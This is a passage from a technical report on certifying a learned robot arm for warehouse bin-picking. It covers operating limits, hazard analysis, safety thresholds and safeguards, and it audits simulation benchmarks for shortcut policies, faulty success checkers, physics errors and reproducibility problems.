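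The records kept by Wang and colleagues can also serve as a template for the software entries. They include the code version, model file, launch command, random seed, graphics processor and graphics driver.

### Operating limits that a tester can sample

Operating limits are better written as numeric ranges. A phrase like "normal warehouse conditions" is no use, because two laboratories would set up different scenes and both could claim to have followed it. Kim's simulated scenes have objects that weigh 50 grams to 2 kilograms and measure 2 to 12 centimetres, with up to five obstacles, lighting of 200 to 2,000 lux and camera tilts of up to 5 degrees. A computer can generate a scene at random from ranges like these, and a laboratory can then set up a close match on a table.

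For the hypothetical robot, the limits might read:

- Items: 20 listed types of packaged goods, 50 grams to 1 kilogram, with no glass and no blades.
- Poses: one to twelve items in the tote, in any orientation, including items that touch or overlap.
- Lighting: 300 to 1,000 lux at the tote, with no direct sunlight.
- Instructions: one listed item and one bin, in the worker's own words, in English.
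- People: one trained adult on the bin side of the table, with or without gloves, who may reach into the bins but not the tote.

The document also has to state how often the tester draws each kind of scene, because a success rate is an average over scenes. With the same arm, Kim's scripted program succeeded in 33.3% of episodes when the scenes covered the full ranges evenly and in 63.9% when they came from a narrower region. A tester could match the mix of work expected at the buyer's site, which gives the success rate the buyer is likely to see, or cover the ranges evenly, which includes more of the rare cases. Either choice is defensible if the tester makes it before testing.

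An average can also hide a consistent failure. If the 20 item types are equally common, an arm that always drops two of them and always succeeds with the other 18 scores 90%. The certifier can require a minimum success rate for each item type, or the manufacturer can take those two types off the list.

Separate ranges cause trouble when the conditions interact. Kim fitted a formula for the friction at which the scripted program succeeds half the time:

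μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

Here m is the object's mass in kilograms. The formula gives about 0.43 for a 100-gram object and 0.82 for a 1-kilogram one, so the heavier object needs a much less slippery surface. A limit that allows any mass up to 1 kilogram and any packaging includes heavy items in slippery film, which this program would mostly drop. A lower mass limit for slippery packaging would be better.

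Wording is harder to put into ranges. Wang and colleagues tested their six models on LIBERO-Para, a benchmark that rephrases instructions without changing their meaning. Success ranged from 51% to 82%, although the models had been within 1.6 points of one another on the original wording. The model Cosmos Policy scored 71% on LIBERO-Para but 89% on the changed instructions in another benchmark, LIBERO-Plus. So there is no single success rate for "any reasonable wording". The tester needs a defined pool of instructions, perhaps collected from workers, with some held back from the manufacturer. The manufacturer could instead let workers pick from a fixed menu, which makes the test much easier but gives up much of the reason for using a language model.

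Someone or something also has to enforce each limit. *The Law of Task-Achieving Body Motion* (2026) defines a formal scope for robot manipulation, made up of tasks, environments, robots, a physics model and the ranges of physical values for which that model holds. If a measured value falls outside its range, the method abstains. A VLA policy normally has no such check and will output movements for almost any image it receives. The hypothetical robot would therefore need a light sensor that pauses the arm, a way to reject overweight items, and a worker who knows what may go into the tote.

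### From hazards to thresholds

Task success is the easier criterion to define. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a simulated benchmark for moving parts between factory processes, sets explicit completion conditions and a time limit for each task before the episode starts, with the limit derived from the transport schedule. For the hypothetical robot, success could mean placing the named item undamaged in the named bin within 30 seconds, without human help.

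To define an unsafe event, the manufacturer needs a hazard analysis. One established method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed. Older methods look mainly for broken components. STPA also covers accidents in which every component works as designed, as *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains, and that suits a policy that can reach into an occupied bin with no part at fault. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to learned controllers, lists five steps. For the hypothetical robot they might go as follows:

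1. Define the losses and hazards. One loss is an injured hand, and the matching hazard is an arm that moves into a bin while a hand is there.
2. Draw the control structure. The worker instructs the policy, the policy sends movements to the controller, and the cameras and joint sensors report back.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. The policy might start a move towards an occupied bin, or open the gripper too early.
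4. Find out how each could happen. The arm may block the camera's view of the hand, or the hand may arrive in the middle of an action chunk.
5. Write a requirement that prevents it. For example, the arm must stop before it reaches a hand that enters a bin, whatever the policy commands.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) says the record of each hazard should state who or what could be harmed, what triggers the hazard, which signals reveal it and how severe it could be. It also notes that STPA can't guarantee a complete model, so later tests may uncover hazards the analysts missed.

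The signals matter because a tester has to be able to count unsafe events. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) describes a filter for an electrical hazard, the short circuit that can occur when a metal object touches two battery terminals at different voltages. The filter checks for this hazard using the geometry of the workcell, that is, where things are. The manufacturer of the hypothetical robot could similarly count an unsafe event whenever an item falls outside the tote and bins, the arm or its load touches the worker however lightly, or an item that could injure a hand ends up in a bin.

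Li and colleagues define a safety violation rate as the share of episodes with at least one unsafe action. The 1% requirement has the same form, so an episode with three collisions counts once, and a dropped roll of tape counts as much as a bruised finger. The test report should therefore list each type of event separately, even if the pass criterion adds them up.

The 1% threshold is also far too lenient for serious injuries. At 30 seconds an episode, the robot completes 120 episodes an hour, so a rate just under 1% allows about one unsafe event an hour. By contrast, according to IBF Solutions, the ISO 10218-2 default for the protective stop, which halts a robot when a person comes too close, is performance level d, meaning a chance of failure below one in a million per hour. The two rates are about a million times apart, although they measure different things, since a failed stop is not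 itself an injury. The 1% criterion can cover dropped goods and light touches, but injuries such as crushed fingers need a separate, much stricter one.

The last number is the confidence level. Testers use it and the trial results to calculate a lower confidence bound on the success rate and an upper confidence bound on the rate of unsafe events. The robot passes if the lower bound is at least 90% and the upper bound is below 1%. If its true success rate or true rate of unsafe events doesn't meet the limit, it has at most a one-in-twenty chance of passing. To pass reliably, a robot needs a true success rate above 90%, and how far above depends on the number of trials.

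Kim's deployment gate requires at least 92% grasp success, at most 3% drops and no collisions, along with two limits relative to a baseline. It applies these thresholds to the observed results without a confidence level, which would account for the number of episodes tested. Zero collisions in 68 episodes, the size of Kim's test suite for VLA models, is much weaker evidence than zero in 20,000.

### Certifying a safeguard around the model

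Engineers disagree about how much the safety case, the structured argument that the robot is acceptably safe, should depend on the model. In one approach, the certifier assumes that the model may command any movement at any time, and certifies an independent safety function that keeps people safe anyway.

The main argument for this approach is that engineers can show that a stop circuit meets the failure rate just described, but in practice cannot show this for a large network. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that safety training inside a model creates no barrier between a bad decision and the motors, so nothing else stops the arm when the model gets something new wrong. Developers seem to accept this. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes models designed to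 stop when a person enters their area, but states that the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

A safeguard can replace an unsafe action as well as stop the arm. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) splits a policy into a large model that interprets images and instructions and a very small network that picks the final action. The small network also receives simple safety readings, such as distances to obstacles. It has only two layers of 32 units, so software can check its behaviour over whole regions of inputs, whatever the large model passes to it. A runtime shield replaces unsafe actions in the regions that the check did not show to be safe.

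The tests used robots that drive or walk to a goal, which is an easier problem than handling objects. In simulation, the shield cut violations from 2.7% of episodes to none for the version built on the VLA model SmolVLA, but the success rate fell from 80.1% to 68.2%, even though the shield changed only about one action in ninety. The other three versions lost at most 2.4 points. A loss of 12 points would take the hypothetical robot from a comfortable pass at 95% to a clear failure.

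Under this approach, testers should measure stopping with the worst commands the controller will accept, because the policy's usual movements may be slower and gentler. They also inject faults into the sensors and the stop circuit. They must measure task success with the safeguard switched on, and the document should state in advance that an episode that times out after a protective stop counts as a task failure. Otherwise, a manufacturer could tune the safeguard to stop at the slightest movement for the safety test and relax it for the success test. The safety evidence depends little on the weights, so much of it can remain valid after a model update.

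### Testing the model itself

The opposing view is that a safe stop can't prevent harms that depend on meaning. Kim, Chen and colleagues give the example of handing someone a knife, which a physical filter may classify as an ordinary handover. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, in *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, mention giving a cup of hot coffee to a child. In both cases the arm can move slowly, keep its distance and avoid pressing on anyone, and still cause an injury.

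HazardArena has the best evidence that current models make such mistakes. On the physical Franka arm, with a soft mannequin in place of an infant, the π0 version trained only on harmless tasks completed 89% of the safe handovers and 82% of the matching dangerous ones, which need nearly the same movement. A force limit or a distance sensor would have been unlikely to stop either kind.

Stopping can also be the wrong response. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) notes that sudden braking may spill a hot drink and that a dropped object may hurt someone. It also notes that most runtime filters assume the hazards are already known. These concerns matter less for a table-top arm handling packaged goods than for a kitchen robot, but testers should still check what happens to a 1-kilogram item when the arm brakes hard above a bin.

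A test of the model needs paired scenes like those in HazardArena, because failure at a dangerous task is evidence of refusal only if the policy can do the harmless version. The tester also has to count near misses, such as a robot that carries a blade to the bin and drops it at the edge. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) suggests a range of difficulty, from instructions that openly ask for harm to ordinary instructions in scenes with a hidden trap. All of this evidence applies only to the weights tested, so new weights generally need new tests.

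A policy can meet the 1% requirement even if it mishandles every dangerous item. If one episode in a thousand contains such an item, the policy has an unsafe event in only 0.1% of episodes. The certifier should therefore set a separate threshold for the dangerous scenes alone. Even the improved version of π0 would not yet meet a 1% threshold on them. Its rate of 0.4% comes from two completions in 500 attempts, which is too few attempts to show a rate below 1% at 95% confidence.

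A possible compromise is a second model that judges each instruction and scene and blocks the dangerous ones. Chen and colleagues tried this in simulation with Qwen3-VL-32B, a general vision-language model. It caught every electrical and fire hazard but none of the hazards to property, and it flagged about 10% of harmless cases. Such a judge may be worth having, but it is also a learned model and needs testing too.

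Kim, Chen and colleagues conclude that robots need both physical and semantic safeguards. Their position paper has no experiment to test this, but the conclusion fits the evidence. For the hypothetical robot, a certified sensor and stop circuit should protect the worker from the moving arm, because tests of the model can't demonstrate the necessary failure rate. Tests of the model should cover the risk from what goes into the bins. The operating limits already exclude blades, which removes most of that risk with little drawback, but a worker may still leave a box cutter in the tote, so the testers should put one there and see what the robot does.

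## Choosing benchmarks and checking what their scores measure

Once the claim, the operating limits and the pass criteria are written down, the certifier needs tests. The simulated benchmarks that researchers already use are the obvious place to look. No standard appears to explain how to choose among them for a certificate, but since 2025 several research groups have audited the popular ones, and a certifier can use their methods.

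### The five main suites

*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) audits the five suites that appear most often in recent work on general-purpose robot policies. LIBERO is by far the most popular, and the audit found 79 papers reporting its results in March 2026 alone.

| Suite | What the robot does | How the usual test works |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | Moves everyday objects as instructed | Four sets of ten tasks (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long) with stored starting states |
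| CALVIN | Carries out chains of five instructed tasks at a table with blocks | Training on three table scenes, testing on a fourth; the score is the average number of tasks completed out of five |
| SimplerEnv | Repeats tasks from real laboratory set-ups, such as stacking blocks | For the WidowX arm, four tasks with 24 fixed starting states each |
| RoboCasa | Does kitchen tasks | Computer-generated kitchens and objects |
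| RoboTwin 2.0 | Does 50 tasks with two arms | A clean setting and a randomised one with clutter and changed lighting |

A certifier could ask three questions to decide whether a suite can serve as evidence. Can the suite run the certified configuration? Does scoring well require the ability named in the certificate? Does the software score each episode correctly?

Most published scores describe weights that will never control the certified arm, because developers usually fine-tune a model on a suite's own demonstrations before testing it there. For the hypothetical tote-and-bin robot, the certifier needs software that can load the actual arm, cameras, tote and bins. The audits help mainly by showing which parts of the existing suites are worth reusing.

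### Scoring well without reading the instruction

Jiang and colleagues call a policy a shortcut if it reaches a high score without the ability the score is supposed to measure. To look for one, they built a deliberately simple policy with about 90 million parameters, which joins a general image encoder to a small network that outputs actions. It has no language encoder, and they did not pretrain it on large robot datasets. LIBERO takes its instructions from a short public list, so they could replace each instruction with a learned code, in effect a task number.

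This policy scored 99.0% on LIBERO's Spatial tasks, 100% on Object and 98.8% on Goal, each within one point of the best published result. On the Long tasks it scored 92.4%, while the best published result is 98.8%. The published scores for OpenVLA, which is almost 80 times larger, range from 53.7% to 88.4%. This comparison somewhat overstates the small policy's advantage, because Jiang and colleagues chose whichever training checkpoint scored best on the test itself. LIBERO's rules allow this, but without that selection the policy's average falls from 97.6% to 95.1%.

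A high LIBERO score therefore doesn't show whether a policy can understand language. The tote-and-bin certificate covers instructions "in the worker's own words", which a policy that works from a task number could not follow.

The other suites are harder for the small policy. It completed an average of 3.24 tasks out of five on CALVIN's usual test, where the best published result is 4.78. It reached 60.4% on RoboTwin 2.0, against 95.8%, and 18.8% on RoboCasa, against 79.2%. On SimplerEnv, where it needed a text encoder because the training data has no fixed list of instructions, it never succeeded. But an average over a suite can hide easy tasks. In RoboTwin's clean setting, the small policy put cans into a plastic box 97% of the time and bottles into a dustbin only 9% of the time. A certifier might well pick the can task because it resembles bin packing, but a policy can master it without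 reading the instruction.

For the tote-and-bin arm, testers can prevent this shortcut by running the same starting scene several times and changing the item and bin named in the instruction. The wordings withheld from the manufacturer also help, because a fixed list won't cover them.

### Gains that nobody can confirm

Researchers usually present a new policy as the best so far. To check this properly, they would need to compare two policies episode by episode from the same starting states and count how often one succeeds where the other fails. Most papers publish only averages, so Jiang and colleagues worked out which gaps between averages must be statistically significant, and which cannot be, whatever the unpublished episode results were.

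Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks with 50 episodes each, and the previous best score is 95%. By their formulas, a new policy that succeeds in only one or two more episodes cannot be significantly better at the 5% level, while one that succeeds in eleven more, a gain of 2.2 points, must be. For gains in between, significance depends on results that outsiders can't see.

Only 19.8% of the LIBERO claims and 19.7% of the SimplerEnv claims were provably significant, compared with 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. Many of the remaining claims are inconclusive and may still be true. RoboCasa and RoboTwin also have fewer published results, which leaves larger gaps between those results.

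This weakness matters less for a certificate than for a leaderboard, but it is still a good reason to require the result of every episode.

### Policies that fit the test too closely

In CALVIN's training data, the blocks can start anywhere within a range, but the usual test always puts them in the same positions. Jiang and colleagues drew new positions from the training range and changed nothing else. X-VLA, a VLA model with 0.9 billion parameters, then completed an average of 3.14 tasks per five-task sequence, down from 4.17. It completed all five tasks in 459 of 1,000 sequences, down from 709. The averages for two older policies fell by 0.75 and 0.50 tasks. Jiang and colleagues attributed the drop to overfitting because the training range covered the new positions.

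A change to SimplerEnv's block-stacking task is closer to the tote-and-bin arm's work. When the blocks started on top of other blocks instead of on the table, X-VLA's success rate fell from 59.7% to 31.3%. Jiang and colleagues suspect that policies learn to assume every block sits on the table, because a single fixed camera makes height hard to judge. That assumption would also fail in a tote with overlapping items.

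They also tried a milder change, drawing fresh samples from the test's own scene generator. With new LIBERO starting states and 10,000 episodes per policy, the scores of three policies changed by less than one point. New CALVIN task sequences changed scores by at most 0.11 tasks. This is a problem for a certifier who plans to rely on secret random seeds to keep the test honest. On CALVIN, secret sequences would have exposed almost nothing, because the weakness was the narrow range of scenes. The tester has to draw scenes from across the full operating limits.

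### Training data from next door

SimplerEnv doesn't restrict training data, so a high score alone doesn't show that a policy can cope with the difference between real-robot recordings and simulation. Researchers usually train on real recordings and then test in simulation, but Jiang and colleagues trained four policies in the simulator itself, one per task. Each policy had 22 million parameters and learned from 120 scripted demonstrations, with objects within a few millimetres of the official starting positions. Together the four succeeded in 91 of 96 episodes. The reported result for X-VLA, which has broad pretraining and is about 40 times the size of each policy, is 92 of 96.

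A manufacturer seeking a certificate can reasonably train close to the test, for example by collecting demonstrations with the buyer's own tote and items. If the test covers the operating limits, a high score is still evidence that the system works within them. But if the test has 24 starting states and the certificate covers thousands, the score may not hold for the untested states. The certifier then needs the record of the fine-tuning data, which is already on the configuration list, and some scenes that the manufacturer has not seen.

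### LIBERO with changed scenes and instructions

Two extensions of LIBERO test for similar weaknesses with more drastic changes. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that LIBERO's test tasks repeat its training tasks, with the same instruction, objects, background and success condition, and only slight shifts in the starting positions. They changed the objects' appearance, the positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. Models that scored above 90% on LIBERO fell to zero under some of these changes. When they removed the salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for where the bottle normally stands. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm made nearly the same movement as before.

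*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven factors across 10,030 tasks. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to 59.7% when the camera view changed, to 37.2% when the arm started in a different posture, and to 81.5% when the instructions were rewritten. The smaller drop for rewritten instructions may reflect the model ignoring them, since a blank instruction left its success on the Object tasks largely unchanged. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, and models tended to carry out the original task.

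Newer models do much better, so the failures reported in 2025 may not apply to them. *LIBERO-Plus* put the best released model at 69.6% overall in 2025. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8%, with π0.5 only 2.1 points behind. Training on varied scenes can account for large gains on some factors. When Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, success under changed camera views rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with changed starting postures it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

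Scores under the same benchmark name may also come from different tests. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) ran one episode on each of 1,506 tasks, a 15% sample of LIBERO-Plus. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) ran 20 episodes per task on LIBERO-PRO, while Zhou, Xu and colleagues ran 50.

Jiang and colleagues object that the changed scenes lie outside LIBERO's training data, so a drop in score may show that a policy generalizes weakly rather than that LIBERO is a bad test. The objection is fair as a point about LIBERO, and it is why they kept their own changes inside the training range. For a certificate, the cause of a drop matters less than whether the changed scene lies within the operating limits. LIBERO-Plus moves the camera to as much as twice its normal distance and swings it around the scene by 15 degrees or more. This robot's camera is bolted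 above the tote, so failures under those changes are irrelevant. New item positions and new wordings are everyday conditions for the robot, so failures under them count against it whatever the cause.

Some of the lowest LIBERO-PRO scores result from a software error. *Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the software took the instruction from an out-of-date file name. In one task, the policy was instructed to turn the stove on, but the checker required it to be off. With the correct instructions, π0.5's success on the changed Spatial tasks rose from 0.4% to 53.2%. Its scores with changed object positions rose by at most five points, so the sensitivity to position seems to be real.

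### Success checkers that get it wrong

All these results depend on the success checker. Developers commonly validate a checker by running a scripted expert and confirming that the checker passes the run. But a learned policy gets into states the expert never reaches, because it may stop halfway or complete the task another way. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked in those states for false successes, where the checker passes a robot that has not done what the instruction asks, and false failures, where it fails a robot that has.

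They audited RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 (a large successor to RoboCasa) and RoboDojo, a newer suite that pairs simulation with real robots. Their tool, SimAudit, uses language models in four steps:

1. Read. A model writes down, from the instruction alone, what must be true when the task is done. From the code alone, it writes down what the checker accepts.
2. Guess. It compares the two descriptions and proposes up to four states that the checker would misjudge.
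3. Stage. It writes a short program that brings about each state in the simulator, by ordinary robot motion where possible, and runs the original checker there.
4. Review. A separate model looks at images of the scene, without seeing the code, and judges whether the robot has done the task.

The model proposed 568 states across 142 tasks, and for 183 of those states the checker returned the verdict the model had predicted. After the review and the removal of duplicates, 61 defects remained in 49 tasks, 40 of them false successes and 21 false failures. Two people examined all 61 and agreed with every one.

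| Cause | Defects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 17 | A bottle counts as shaken once the robot has lifted it 3 cm |
| Indirect signal | 16 | A computer mouse counts as placed while the gripper holds it 21 cm above the stand, because the checker reads the "open" command and not the fingers |
| Unstated requirement | 15 | The robot picks up two bottles as instructed and fails because they are not at the centre of the table |
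| Loose geometry | 10 | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it |
| Momentary success | 3 | A stack of blocks counts while it is toppling |

The main type of checker error varies by suite. In RoboCasa365, 17 of the 18 defects were false successes, while in RoboDojo 9 of the 12 were false failures. RoboTwin had many of both. Lowering all simulated scores would therefore be wrong for some suites, so the certifier has to audit each checker. This is practical, since an audit costs an average of $0.78 and takes 18 minutes per task. It can't prove a checker correct, though, because it finds only the errors that the model checks for.

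Song and colleagues repaired the checkers by three rules. A checker should measure the physical state, such as whether the fingers press on the object, rather than the last command. It should test every condition stated in the instruction and no others. Those conditions must hold for one second before the episode counts as a success. To check that the repairs had not made the tasks too hard, they ran the repaired checkers on 1,233 expert episodes, and every episode passed. The 61 staged states are now a regression test for the repaired code.

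The same episodes were then scored with both the old and new checkers. The largest change was for the VPP policy on RoboDojo, where 10 of 110 verdicts (9.1%) changed, all on tasks with known defects, and the success rate rose from 30.0% to 39.1%. Over all 50 RoboTwin tasks, between 3.1% and 5.6% of each policy's verdicts changed. The ranking of the policies stayed the same on all three suites.

A certifier needs accurate absolute scores, even if a stable ranking of models may reassure a researcher. On RoboTwin, LingBot-VA, a model that predicts future video along with its actions, dropped from 93.1% to 90.0%, which would leave no margin above a 90% requirement. Scores on single tasks can change far more. In one task, the robot has to press a bell, but the simulator reports contact when the gripper is still up to 2 cm away. X-VLA's score on that task fell from 95% to 20% once the gripper had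 to touch the bell.

For the tote-and-bin arm, a sound checker would confirm that the named item rests inside the named bin and that the fingers exert no force on it, with both conditions holding for one second. It would not require a particular orientation, because the instruction doesn't specify one.

### Wrong instructions, broken scenes and one-gram hammers

Chen, Zhou and colleagues found the same problem when VLA models that had been sped up by approximating their calculations scored higher than the originals on some tasks, even though the approximation adds no ability. They traced such cases by hand, plotting the objects' paths against the region that each checker accepts. They then extended the search to seven benchmarks, including LIBERO and both of its extensions, and found 22 bugs and four design limitations. Seven of the bugs concern seeds and unmatched scenes, which affect repeatability,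 and the other 15 change the task or how the software scores it.

Nine of those 15 are mismatches between the instruction, the demonstrations and the checker. In RoboTwin's shoe task, the robot has to place a shoe on a mat, but the checker also requires the toe to point a certain way, which the instruction doesn't mention. Removing that condition raised the original model's score from 65% to 74% and the fastest version's from 68% to only 69%, which put the original model ahead. In VLABench, another of the seven, one instruction is to grasp a painting, but the demonstrations and the checker involve pressing a button.

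The remaining six arise before the robot moves. Some are wrong instructions, like the one about the stove, and others are impossible or trivial scenes. In one RoboCasa task, the counter that the objects start on could also be their destination, so the episode counted as a success from the start. After the repair, π0.5's score on the task fell from 20% to 0%.

Permissive checkers are one of the design limitations. In a task where the robot must pick up bottles and drop them into a dustbin, a faster version of the model knocked a bottle off the table. It rolled into the accepted region, and the checker recorded a success. Chen, Zhou and colleagues then required the gripper to be above the bin just before the bottle fell in. The original model's success rate stayed at 24%, while the faster version's dropped from 28% to 22%.

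Unrealistic masses had the largest effects. More than 60% of the places where RoboTwin's code creates a movable object use a default mass of 10 grams, and its hammer weighs one gram. With a realistic 600-gram hammer, the original model's success fell from 79% to 27% and the fastest version's from 87% to 19%. On another task, making a desk fan heavier moved the original model from 21 points behind the fastest version to 5 points ahead. LIBERO has the same problem. Success at putting a mug in a microwave fell from 94% to 60% when the mug weighed 300 grams. Part of these drops presumably comes from training on demonstrations with the light objects, since retraining with the heavier fan raised the original model's success from 38% to 53%.

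These reversals are compatible with the stable rankings that Song and colleagues found by comparing different models and averaging over many tasks. Chen, Zhou and colleagues compared near-copies of one model on single tasks, some of which they had picked because the results looked odd, and some of the smaller reversals may be due to chance. The effect of mass is too large to dismiss as chance. The tote-and-bin arm's items weigh between 50 grams and 1 kilogram, so a simulated test with 10-gram items would fall outside the operating limits. This can be fixed by weighing the real items and editing the simulated masses to match.

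### Objects that fly out of the bin

The physics engine can also spoil a correct placement, most often in thin-walled containers such as totes and bins. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, recorded LingBot-VA placing a can in a basket in RoboTwin. In one simulation step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres a second, although the robot was not touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark scored the attempt as a failure. The engine, PhysX, had wrongly detected an overlap of about two centimetres between the can and the basket wall, and it removed the overlap all at once.

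On five container tasks, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures contained such a fault. After Zhou, Wu and colleagues changed one threshold in the collision code, the fault did not occur in 100 new episodes, and the model succeeded in 98 of them, up from 89. Its results on 39 other tasks barely changed. Five models also ranked in the same order in the repaired engine as in tests on a real robot, which they had not in the original engine. LIBERO runs on a different engine, MuJoCo, and showed the fault in only 2 of 400 episodes.

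The way testers correct for such a fault can change the score substantially. LingBot-VA's reported rate on the five tasks was 83.1%. When Zhou, Wu and colleagues replayed the affected episodes with the fault suppressed, the rate was 87.3%, and when they left those episodes out, it was 98.0%. Under a 90% requirement, the model would pass only if those episodes were left out, so the certifier should have the engine repaired before the test and then count every episode.

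Manufacturers have an incentive to report faults like this one, which lower their scores. They gain nothing by reporting a checker that records a success while the item is still in the gripper, so the certifier has to look for false successes itself.

### A checklist for the tote-and-bin arm

This checklist is a proposal based on the audits. The certifier should complete it and freeze the repaired software before anyone scores the manufacturer's policy.

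1. Load the certified arm, gripper, cameras, tote and bins, and run the certified weights without retraining. Reject the suite if it works only with its own robot.
2. Compare the simulated items, weights, positions and lighting with the operating limits. Repair wrong values. Reject the suite if it cannot represent something essential, such as items that overlap in the tote.
3. Run each starting scene with several items and bins in the instruction, with wordings held back from the manufacturer, and with no instruction at all. If the policy often fetches the item the tester had in mind without an instruction, add more choices to the scene. Reject any task where that doesn't help.
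4. Draw new scenes from the full operating limits and compare the results with those from the suite's stored scenes. If the stored scenes give clearly higher scores, use the new ones.
5. Print the instruction that the policy actually receives, and confirm that the task is possible and not already complete at the start. Repair or remove any task that fails.
6. Audit every checker for both kinds of error. Include an item held above the bin, an item on the rim, an item in the wrong bin and an item that the arm has knocked in. Repair the code, then run the scripted expert again. Reject the suite if the checker's code is not available.
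7. Place every item in every bin with a scripted program, and look for objects that move without a cause. Repair the engine, or reject the suite for tasks with containers.
8. Save the result of every episode, with enough data to replay it.

None of the five main suites would pass as released, because none contains this arm with its tote and bins. LIBERO's tasks also barely test language, so it is best used only to check that the software runs properly. CALVIN's blocks and SimplerEnv's few fixed scenes are too different from packaged goods in a tote to be worth repairing. RoboCasa could supply varied objects. RoboTwin 2.0 is the best starting point because it already has container tasks, randomised scenes and published repairs for its checkers and physics. The certifier would still have to replace its two arms with the certified one and correct the weights.

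## Making a simulated result repeat across software and computers

Two laboratories can run the same weights on the same repaired suite, with scenes, instructions and checkers suitable for certifying the tote-and-bin arm, and still get different scores. The difference can come from the settings that connect the model to the simulator, the random draws that create each episode, rounding inside the computer, or the computer's response time.

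### Settings between the model and the simulator

Models and simulators often can't share one software installation. LIBERO needs Python 3.8, while another benchmark, ManiSkill2, needs Python 3.10. The models CogACT and X-VLA need incompatible versions of the same library. An engineer who runs such programs in one installation has to change their code or the software versions they use, which may alter the score.

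vla-eval, the harness that Choi and colleagues published in March 2026, avoids this by running the model and the benchmark as separate programs. The benchmark runs in a container, a sealed package that holds the simulator, its libraries and its scene files at fixed versions. It sends each observation over a network connection to a model server, which has its own isolated libraries, and waits for the server to return actions. This design could also help a certifier, because the model server could run on the robot's own computer while the simulator runs on a workstation. The simulated test would then cover the certified computer too.

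Choi and colleagues used the harness to re-run six models with public weights. Each cell gives the published score first and the re-run score second.

| Model | LIBERO (%) | CALVIN (tasks out of 5) | SimplerEnv (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 → 76.2 | – | – |
| π0.5 | 96.9 → 97.7 | – | – |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 → 96.7 | – | – |
| GR00T N1.6 | 97.0 → 94.9 | – | 67.7 → 59.7 |
| DB-CogACT | 94.9 → 94.7 | 4.06 → 4.02 | 69.5 → 63.5 |
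| X-VLA | 98.1 → 97.4 | 4.43 → 4.30 | 95.8 → 94.8 |

DB-CogACT's six-point gap on SimplerEnv may be chance, since a rate of about 64% over 96 episodes has a standard error of five points. GR00T's gap is more troubling. The model expects the gripper's position and orientation as input, but only an internal version of SimplerEnv supplies them, not the official one. Without that input, the model scored 0%. Choi and colleagues wrote patches that raised the score to 59.7%, but the cause of the remaining eight-point gap is unknown. A certifier should treat the published score as unreproduced.

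Containers fix the software versions, but the two programs can still interpret the numbers passed between them differently. For example, the wrong robot-state input cut X-VLA's LIBERO score to 42%, and mixing up target positions with changes from the current position gave 0%. Both formats consist of seven numbers, so the software can't detect the mistake. If the simulator reads a target of 40 centimetres as a change, each action tells the arm to move another 40 centimetres.

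A simulated result also depends on the time limit. When Jiang, Tan and colleagues held four policies to SimplerEnv's standard limit of 60 steps on the block-stacking task, some scores differed from the published ones. Several developers had used longer limits, which make the task easier.

vla-eval supports 14 benchmarks, but Choi and colleagues have reproduced published scores on only the three in the table. RoboTwin 2.0, the best starting point for the tote-and-bin arm, is not among them, so the certifier would have to do that work.

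### One orientation, two sets of numbers

A mistake with OpenVLA-OFT shows how such an error arises. The simulator stores the gripper's orientation as a quaternion, which is four numbers (w, x, y, z). For a rotation by an angle θ about an axis, w = cos(θ/2), and (x, y, z) is the unit vector along the axis multiplied by sin(θ/2). The model instead takes three numbers, the components of a vector that points along the axis and has length θ. The conversion computes the angle as θ = 2 arccos(w).

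Every orientation has two quaternions, because reversing all four signs leaves the orientation unchanged. For example, if one quaternion represents a turn of 182°, the other represents a turn of 178° in the opposite direction. OpenVLA-OFT's code doesn't change the signs, so its angles run from 0° to 360°. Choi and colleagues' first version reversed the signs whenever the scalar component w was negative, which kept every angle at or below 180°.

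Suppose a gripper pointing straight down corresponds to a half turn about the x axis, and the arm tilts the gripper slightly during a task. The angles in the last two columns are in radians.

| Gripper's turn | w | Input the model learned from | Input after the sign reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 178° | 0.017 | (3.11, 0, 0) | (3.11, 0, 0) |
| 182° | −0.017 | (3.18, 0, 0) | (−3.11, 0, 0) |

The gripper has moved by four degrees, so the first number should rise by 0.07, but with the sign reversal it falls by 6.2. The training data probably never included that value for a gripper in this position, so the model's next actions may be badly wrong. No error message appears, because both versions are mathematically correct. This mismatch cut OpenVLA-OFT's success from 97% to 83% on LIBERO-Goal and from 95% to 56% on LIBERO-Long. Success may fall more on the long tasks because the arm has more chances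 to cross the half turn.

The manufacturer can remedy this by supplying a few recorded observations, along with the exact numbers that entered the network and the actions that came out. A second laboratory then runs the same observations through its own code and compares the results at each step. The examples have to be chosen with care, because in this case one at 178° would match perfectly and only one beyond 180° would reveal the error.

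### Equal seeds, different episodes

A random seed is a starting number for a random-number generator, and the same seed produces the same sequence of numbers. Episodes run with the same seed can still differ, though laboratories tend to assume they won't. In an audit, Chen, Zhou and colleagues found seven bugs that can cause such differences.

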